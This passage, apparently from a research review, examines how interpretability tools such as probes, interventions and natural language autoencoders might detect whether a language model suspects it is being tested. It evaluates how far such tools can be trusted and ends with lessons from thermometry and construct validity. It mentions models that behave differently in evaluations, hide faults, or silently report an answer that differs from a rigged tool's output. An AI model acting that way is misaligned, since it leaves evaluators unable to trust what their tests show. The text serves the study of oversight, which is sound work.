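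The trend persisted after the researchers excluded direction words like "left" and the two tokens on either side of them, so loudness did not just reflect the presence of those words in the text. The lens also could not replace the probe, since it predicted the move correctly only 26.6% of the time when the researchers used it alone at the loudest layer.

The evidence covers one kind of information in one environment. An attempt to repeat the result for the maze's layout was inconclusive, because the probes could barely decode the layout anywhere. Even so, the gap between 80.0% and 60.9% is a reason to be cautious about negative results. If an evaluator reads only the last token of a prompt and finds no sign of suspicion, suspicion may still have arisen elsewhere in the conversation.

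### Information that the model uses

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations, leaving everything else in them unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two should move toward 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99%, that isn't evidence that it used information about number.

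A test for evaluation awareness could use a model like the one Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints more often in evaluations. If the model uses a "this is a test" state, removing that state during an evaluation should make type hints rarer and leave the quality of the code about the same.

Removing one piece of information cleanly is difficult. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use it, so Harding uses a collection of plausible probes as stand-ins and requires the change to make all their predictions less certain. The same vector also carries other information. A change meant to erase whether a noun is singular might scramble the model's analysis of the sentence, and the output would then get worse because of that damage. Harding therefore proposes training probes for other properties too and checking that the change barely affects their predictions. For test awareness,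 those properties would include whether the text is fictional, formal or about a dangerous subject. Nobody can list every such property, so Harding also suggests making the smallest change that works and comparing it with random changes of the same size.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows why the random comparison matters. In an early experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal, which suggested that the direction influences refusals. A later control steered the model along that direction and along 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random directions flipped many, so a flipped reply was not specific evidence about harmfulness.

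### Broken instruments that return plausible numbers

Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 note describes six ways that tools for studying a model's internals went wrong in one research program on refusals and moral judgment. Each time, the tool returned a number that looked like a finding and gave no error message.

One tool measured how much each component of OLMo-3-7B contributed to the direction associated with refusing a request. The contributions, expressed as shares of the total, should have added up to 1, but they added up to 3.05. Most language models add each component's output directly to the running activation vector, but OLMo-3 rescales it first, and the tool had left out this step. The tool's automatic check required only that the total be at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Including the rescaling brought the total to 0.9999 and also raised the share of the feed-forward steps from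 0.23 to 0.384.

Another failure came from measuring too late in the computation. The program compared how refusals changed when researchers copied in activations from a more harmful version of a request and from a less harmful one. A positive asymmetry score meant that adding harm had the larger effect. Llama's answer was already determined before layer 16. Copying in the less harmful version had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 but almost none at layer 16. Measuring at layer 16 therefore made a leaning toward refusal look hard to reverse in Llama, which scored +0.82 while OLMo scored −0.20. When Reblitz-Richardson compared both models at layer 12, Llama scored −0.28, with a confidence interval that included zero, and OLMo scored −0.54. The difference between the models was 0.26 at layer 12, down from 1.03 at layer 16.

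An evaluator could make the same mistake with test awareness. If she removes the "test" information at a layer after the layers that determine the model's response, the response will not change, and she may wrongly conclude that the model never used the information.

Probe readings can also mislead when they are used to claim that something is absent. One tool measured how strongly a direction overlaps with a set of directions for moral content. At the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions could reach about 0.56. A low score at that token therefore could not show that a direction is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson recommends running every instrument on a known positive case first. An evaluator who reports that a probe found no test awareness should be able to show that the probe detects it at the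 same layer and token when it is present.

The note draws on four models and one research program, and it demonstrates each failure in only one or two of the models, so it can't show how common such failures are.

### What a state is about

A state can carry information that the model uses without representing anything in a way that could be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire isn't an error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Such information can't be false, so a theory of representation needs something more to account for error.

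Harding gives a criterion for when a model misrepresents its input. In her made-up example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until plausible probes classify the word as a noun, without changing their readings of other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation misrepresented the word.

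*Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding about information and use, but it leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria for representation. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. In the homework case, however, the dispute is about whether the state can be wrong, since it might mean "I am being tested" or only "this text looks like an exam".

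Harding's test only partly settles this. Suppose that training has taught a model to write type hints in tests and nowhere else, and that it writes them on the student's homework. A researcher pushes the state toward "ordinary conversation" and the type hints disappear. By the standard of the training task, the output has improved, which suggests that the model had misrepresented the homework as a test. But the same thing would happen if the state correctly represented exam-like text and the model had learned to treat such text as a sign of a test. To tell which property the state represents, the researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed, which requires examples that have only one of them. Harding accepts that if nobody can do this, there may be no fact about which property the state represents. Harding's test is even harder to apply to an ordinary chat model, because no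 training task defines which response to the homework would be better.

#### New kinds of data

Testing a probe on examples where only one of two properties is present can also reveal that it detects the wrong one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a case from their earlier work. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well on new statements of the same kind, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

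Adding negations is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are widely believed and easy to verify online. Data on test awareness has a similar problem. If all the tests come from benchmarks and all the ordinary prompts come from chat logs, a probe can succeed by detecting multiple-choice questions. Safety tests written as casual chat and real requests written like exam questions would expose such a probe.

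#### Standards for belief

Saying that a model *believes* it is being tested is a stronger claim than saying that one of its states represents tests. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer. For test awareness, the clearest such cases are prompts that openly announce an evaluation, but the probe may be detecting only the announcement. Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the probe reads "this is a test" as true, it should read "this is not a test" as false, and rewording the sentence should make little difference. Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects, so one trained on coding exams should also work on the blackmail scenario. Herrmann and Levinstein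 cite some evidence against uniformity. Researchers found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings.

The last standard, use, requires the state to guide the output as a belief would. In one example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", it should start recommending something worse, such as a newspaper. The effect of a belief about being tested is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goals. A model that aims to hide its faults would behave better if it believed it was in a test, but a model without that aim might not change. Unchanged behavior after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the belief is absent.

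### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Recordings could distinguish the sum-only network from the sum-and-difference network, even though the two networks had identical outputs. But even an evaluator who can record and change everything inside a network may still have several incompatible explanations of how it works.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. These methods have different intermediate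 steps, so looking inside the network seems like it should reveal which one it uses.

A standard way to find out is an interchange intervention:

1. Propose that a certain group of units holds an intermediate value, such as "at least one input is 1".
2. Run the network on the inputs (1, 0), where that value is true, and record the group's activations.
3. Run the network on (0, 0) and replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
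4. Compare the output with the proposed method's prediction. Here "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false, so the output should be 1.

A proposal passes if the network's output agrees with the prediction for every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two methods and found 159 passing ways to match the methods' steps to the network's units, including some for each method. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part in terms of logical steps. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

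Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under one search method and from 8 to 3,700 under the other. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect leveled off after four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the experiments don't show how many explanations a language model would have.

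Interchange interventions require a mapping from activations to the steps of the proposed method. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any method for solving it. They also tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible non-linear mapping, they matched a method for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and the match passed 100% of the interchange tests.

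The best reply is that evaluators don't have to allow arbitrary mappings. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if the mapping has to be linear, and in their experiments linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Li and colleagues justify such restrictions because an extremely complex mapping leaves it unclear what anyone has learned about the network. However, some evidence suggests that models store certain information non-linearly, and an evaluator who allows only linear mappings may miss it. The evaluator is also assuming that the model encodes the relevant information linearly, and the interchange tests do not establish this.

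An evaluator can also require an explanation to predict new cases. Sutter and colleagues concede that their theorem covers only the inputs used to construct the mapping, and they call such a mapping an extreme form of overfitting. But they got their perfect score on random networks using held-out sentences of the same kind, so predicting similar new cases is a weak test of an explanation. The new cases have to be ones for which the rival explanations predict different results.

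An evaluator may not need to rule out every rival explanation of a probe reading. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that a complex system need not have one true division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. If two explanations disagree only about which units hold the information that a scenario is a test, an evaluator can often accept either. But she does need to determine whether a state represents "I am being tested" or "this text looks like an exam", because the two predict different behavior in realistic tests.

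A researcher can check whether the state the probe detects represents being tested or just exam-like text by using a safety test written as casual chat, in which the model eventually writes that it suspects a test. If the probe's reading rises shortly before the model writes this, and nothing in the text resembles an exam, the exam explanation's prediction was wrong. If the reading stays low, the state probably doesn't represent being tested, assuming the probe can detect the state at those tokens.

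## Tools that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property that its builder chose in advance. A probe for test awareness, for example, would not reveal that a model had mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian. An activation verbalizer could reveal this because it describes activations in its own words, but for the same reason it can also produce a fluent description of something that is not in the activation.

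### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes, an early method, requires no training. A researcher runs the model she wants to study and saves its activation at one token. She then gives a second copy of the model an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of that copy's activations with the saved one, and lets it finish the sentence. Both copies represent information in the same way, so the second can sometimes use the saved activation as if it had computed that activation itself.

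LatentQA trains the second model for this job. Its training data pairs activations with questions whose answers are known from an earlier instruction in the conversation, such as one telling the model to talk about quantum mechanics. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added other training tasks, such as classifying activations and predicting the text around them, and called the resulting models activation oracles. They tested one on a model trained to get a user to guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle correctly named the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

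Even an oracle's correct answers are hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10%. LatentQA also needs examples with known answers, and nobody has those for a suspicion that a model never expresses.

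### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a verbalizer that learns without known answers, the natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a short English text. Two models do the work:

- The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It reads a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes four or five short passages.
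- The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads only the description and returns a vector.

Training has two stages. In the first, called the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off partway and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

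The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector $\hat h(z)$.
3. Each description earns the reward $-\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$, so the verbalizer learns to favor descriptions with small errors.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to reduce its own error.

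Both models are therefore trained to reduce the same loss, the average squared error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

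Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the fraction is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

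Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper is more careful, noting that the loss does not require a description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

### Reconstruction as a test of descriptions

Reconstruction seems to provide a check that doesn't require knowing what an activation means, because the rebuilt activation can be compared with the original. The reconstructor receives only the description, so if it can rebuild much of the activation, the description must carry information about it. This partly answers Field's challenge by explaining why descriptions vary with activations, but it doesn't yet explain why the descriptions would be true.

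Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right state. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the state. Someone could then replace the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

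A result from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, supports this argument. If activations and reconstructions all have length one, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$. The formula does not depend on what the words in $z$ mean. A verbalizer that always wrote "Korean" for Russian text and "Russian" for Korean text could score as well as an accurate one.

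True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest possible error is 2, the same as with no description.

The defense of the method is that both models already use "Russian" in its ordinary sense when training begins, and the warm start trains them on sensible summaries. In July 2026, researchers tested how much the method depends on those summaries. Using Anthropic's released code, they trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the verbalizers' claims fitted the text.

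| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but more than 99% of the claims from the autoencoder with the false start were still implausible. The training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less plausible.

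The false descriptions probably worked so well in part because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

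Reinforcement learning was much better at removing irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps, presumably because an unchanging sentence takes up space without helping reconstruction.

These experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration, so a larger autoencoder might recover better from a false start. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes accurate claims far more often but explains less variance, about 0.61, which is another reason not to treat variance explained as a measure of truth.

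In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found something like the Russian–Korean swap in small artificial scenarios where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it.

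Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but these tests wouldn't reveal swapped meanings. Given the French word for "Korean", the reconstructor would still produce whatever vector it has learned to associate with Korean.

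### False claims about the text

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading, even though they can't directly check its claims about the model's thinking. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported about 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes.

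Lek and colleagues got worse figures for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge model that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They then gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. Under this reward, the description "horizontal" becomes useful because it rules out vertical directions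 that the noisy copy leaves open. For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were unsupported with the new reward, compared with 78% with the original reward. The share was also lower for the other two models, but most claims were still unsupported in all three.

Descriptions with so many false claims can still reconstruct activations well because reconstruction depends mainly on the gist. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, since in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it is equally insensitive to specific claims, the true figure is closer to 7%. Paraphrasing whole descriptions had little effect, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction.

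In the blackmail case, the description's theme, that the scenario is constructed, therefore deserves more trust than its exact wording. But the 64% figure applies to themes of a text, and nobody has measured a comparable rate for claims about what a model suspects.

### Baselines that read only the text

A verbalizer might also produce the right theme without getting it from the model. The blackmail story is contrived, and a verbalizer that recovered the story from an activation could label it contrived using its own knowledge of such stories.

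*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility for Patchscopes and LatentQA. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizers worked from the target model's activations, and the baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that read the text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

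| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral (8 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The baseline tied with the better verbalizer for Llama3 and beat both for Ministral. Success on these tests therefore does not require privileged access. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama3's activations. When an ordinary Llama3 answered from the reconstructed text, it again averaged about 0.64, so a verbalizer could in principle answer by reconstructing the input text and reading it.

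To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target models' knowledge, the researchers taught target models facts about invented people. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when a person's name hinted at the answer. It was right 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue, and never right when the countries, foods and other answers were also invented.

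The activations may have held little of this knowledge in an easily readable form, which would partly explain those failures. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment revealed a more serious problem. When the researchers taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, even though the target had never learned them.

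Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a different task, predicting how editing a model's prompt would change its behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

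A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labeled features. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily lead to reconstructing behavior better.

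The task favored the transcript because every cause was something in the prompt that a careful reader might notice. A verbalizer might add more when the cause is an unstated suspicion. As with self-reports, an evaluator could check this with a transcript-only baseline, by having a model read the blackmail transcript and guess what the verbalizer would write.

### Steering with edited descriptions

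Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' strongest reply is that editing a description can change the model's behavior predictably. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written anything. They changed the description's rabbits to mice and its carrots to cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two vectors. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference to the activation at the line break, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

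The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might only have made the model more likely to produce that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. But the effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the setup did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

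Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but not that it is a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward a particular output, would respond to the steering in the same way. The experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. If a researcher had written the rabbit and mouse descriptions by hand, the reconstructor would have produced the same steering vector from them, whatever the model had been planning.

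Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims about a text were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighboring tokens, so repetition gives some help in deciding which claims to trust. But the repetitions are not independent, because neighboring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions. Deleting true claims also damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

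Other methods supported the paper's main case studies. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, confirmed this.

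In these cases, the descriptions led researchers to a correct explanation, but they may not have been necessary. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior in four of the paper's case studies to Claude Opus, without the activations, it could guess the cause each time. Independent confirmation is also hardest to get for unspoken suspicions and hidden goals, where evaluators most need it. For test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made a test look more or less like real use and checked whether the descriptions changed.

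### Unspoken calculation

Math problems are useful for testing descriptions of a model's thinking because their intermediate steps are known. In June 2026, researchers gave about 900 competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. They used Anthropic's released autoencoders to describe the activation just before each answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the descriptions.

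One of the best descriptions came from Gemma, which had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Descriptions this good were rare. The table shows Gemma's results on the 123 easiest problems. Llama's results were similar, and Qwen's were much worse.

| The description... | Before 45 correct answers | Before 78 wrong answers |
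|---|---|---|
| mentioned the answer Gemma gave | 84% | 47% |
| singled it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% |
| hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| resembled a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Even the better descriptions may have been guesses. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement alone, the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten attempts as with the real description. The autoencoders were also too imprecise to follow small differences reliably. The researchers made several versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. For all three models, the average activation across the versions was closer to the true activation than the reconstruction was.

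The models may have done little step-by-step reasoning for the tools to find, and autoencoders for stronger models might do better. But one apparent success shows how easily a description can look more informative than it is. Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which neither $2^n - 1$ nor $2^n + 1$ is prime. It answered 561, although the correct answer is 6. According to the description, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the researchers corrected the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

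However, Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. In a steering test on 65 problems that seemed likely to respond, vectors from a problem's own corrected description fixed 11 of Gemma's answers, compared with 10 for vectors made for a different problem.

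## Validating a measurement when the true state cannot be observed

Researchers could grade descriptions of a model's unspoken math because they knew the correct steps, but nobody has such an answer key for a suspicion that a model never states. To check whether a tool measures suspicion accurately, a researcher would have to compare its readings with the model's true states, which she could learn only from a tool she already knew to be accurate.

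The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, gives it in four steps:

1. Someone wants to measure a quantity $X$.
2. She can't observe $X$ directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, $Y$.
3. The inference needs a law, $X = f(Y)$.
4. To test the law she would need values of both $X$ and $Y$, and she has only $Y$.

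For evaluation awareness, $X$ might be how strongly a model suspects it is being tested, and $Y$ how often descriptions of its activations mention a test. Physicists once had the same problem validating measurements of temperature.

### How thermometry escaped the circle

In a liquid thermometer, $Y$ is the height of the column. Makers marked the height in melting ice as 0 and the height in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 but differed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. The best liquid would expand evenly with temperature, but identifying it would require already knowing the temperature.

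Even the fixed points that marked the ends of the scale were uncertain. A fixed point is a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature, and nobody could confirm that with a thermometer before thermometers had fixed points. Early candidates in the NYU notes include melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Investigators could compare candidates with a thermoscope, which shows whether one thing is hotter than another but gives no numbers. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and then used them to correct it. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels different to each hand, but a thermoscope shows that its temperature is the same.

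Chang calls this kind of successive correction epistemic iteration. A new standard has to agree broadly with the old one but can correct it in particular cases. The boiling point went through several rounds of correction. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then did not boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead, because its temperature varied much less. A century later, John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contains no dust. Both fixed points had worked because ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, which the people who adopted them did not know.

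De Luc also tried to find out which thermometer fluid was accurate between the freezing and boiling points. He mixed measured amounts of ice-cold and boiling water and calculated how hot each mixture should be. At a calculated 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. These readings favor mercury only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

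In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354.0°C. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

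Regnault's test can eliminate an instrument, but an instrument that passes could still be consistently wrong. Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is better evidence. In 1837, according to NYU, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current that depends on temperature. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. The current and the expansion of alcohol both depend on temperature but have little else in common, so the two kinds of thermometer are unlikely to share an error.

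Researchers could apply Regnault's test to activation verbalizers by training several on the same model and comparing their descriptions of the same activation. The two Qwen2.5-7B autoencoders, one started from normal summaries and the other from false ones, would fail the test because they made very different claims. The descriptions have to be of the same token because the test assumes a property has one value in a given situation, and a model's suspicion may change over a transcript.

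According to NYU, Chang presents mutual support of this kind as an account of progress, not of justification. That is a limitation for an evaluator, who may have to report on a model within weeks, because thermometry took well over a century to correct its standards.

### Construct validity

A model's suspicion is more like anxiety than temperature, and psychologists have their own way of validating tests for such attributes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a "construct" as an attribute that researchers postulate to explain people's performance on a test. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that attribute.

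Cronbach and Meehl observe that many attributes have no available criterion good enough to count as the truth. Suppose researchers check a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no better evidence than the test score. Researchers should therefore write down how the attribute ought to relate to other things and check as many of those relations as they can, rather than look for a perfect criterion. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of predicted relations a nomological network.

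"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. But the test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Testing further predictions helps to decide between these explanations. The scores correlate with related measures (0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness) but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation. They also differ between known groups, with patients diagnosed with anxiety scoring highest on average. Finally, researchers can sometimes change the attribute experimentally and check whether the scores change with it.

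A measure that fits a prediction too closely is also suspect. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item on a children's intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age, because it would probably be measuring age. An evaluator should be equally suspicious of a tool for detecting when a model thinks it is being tested if the tool flags every evaluation and no ordinary conversation. Models presumably mistake some tests for real requests, so a perfect score would suggest that the tool detects where the text came from, not what the model believes.

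When two measures of the same construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether one of the measures is wrong or the theory connecting them is. Researchers also have to define the construct the same way. If one evaluator uses "evaluation awareness" to mean only suspicion of a safety test, and another also counts recognizing a textbook question, the same evidence can lead them to opposite conclusions about whether a tool is valid.

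Research on language models often skips this validation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities.

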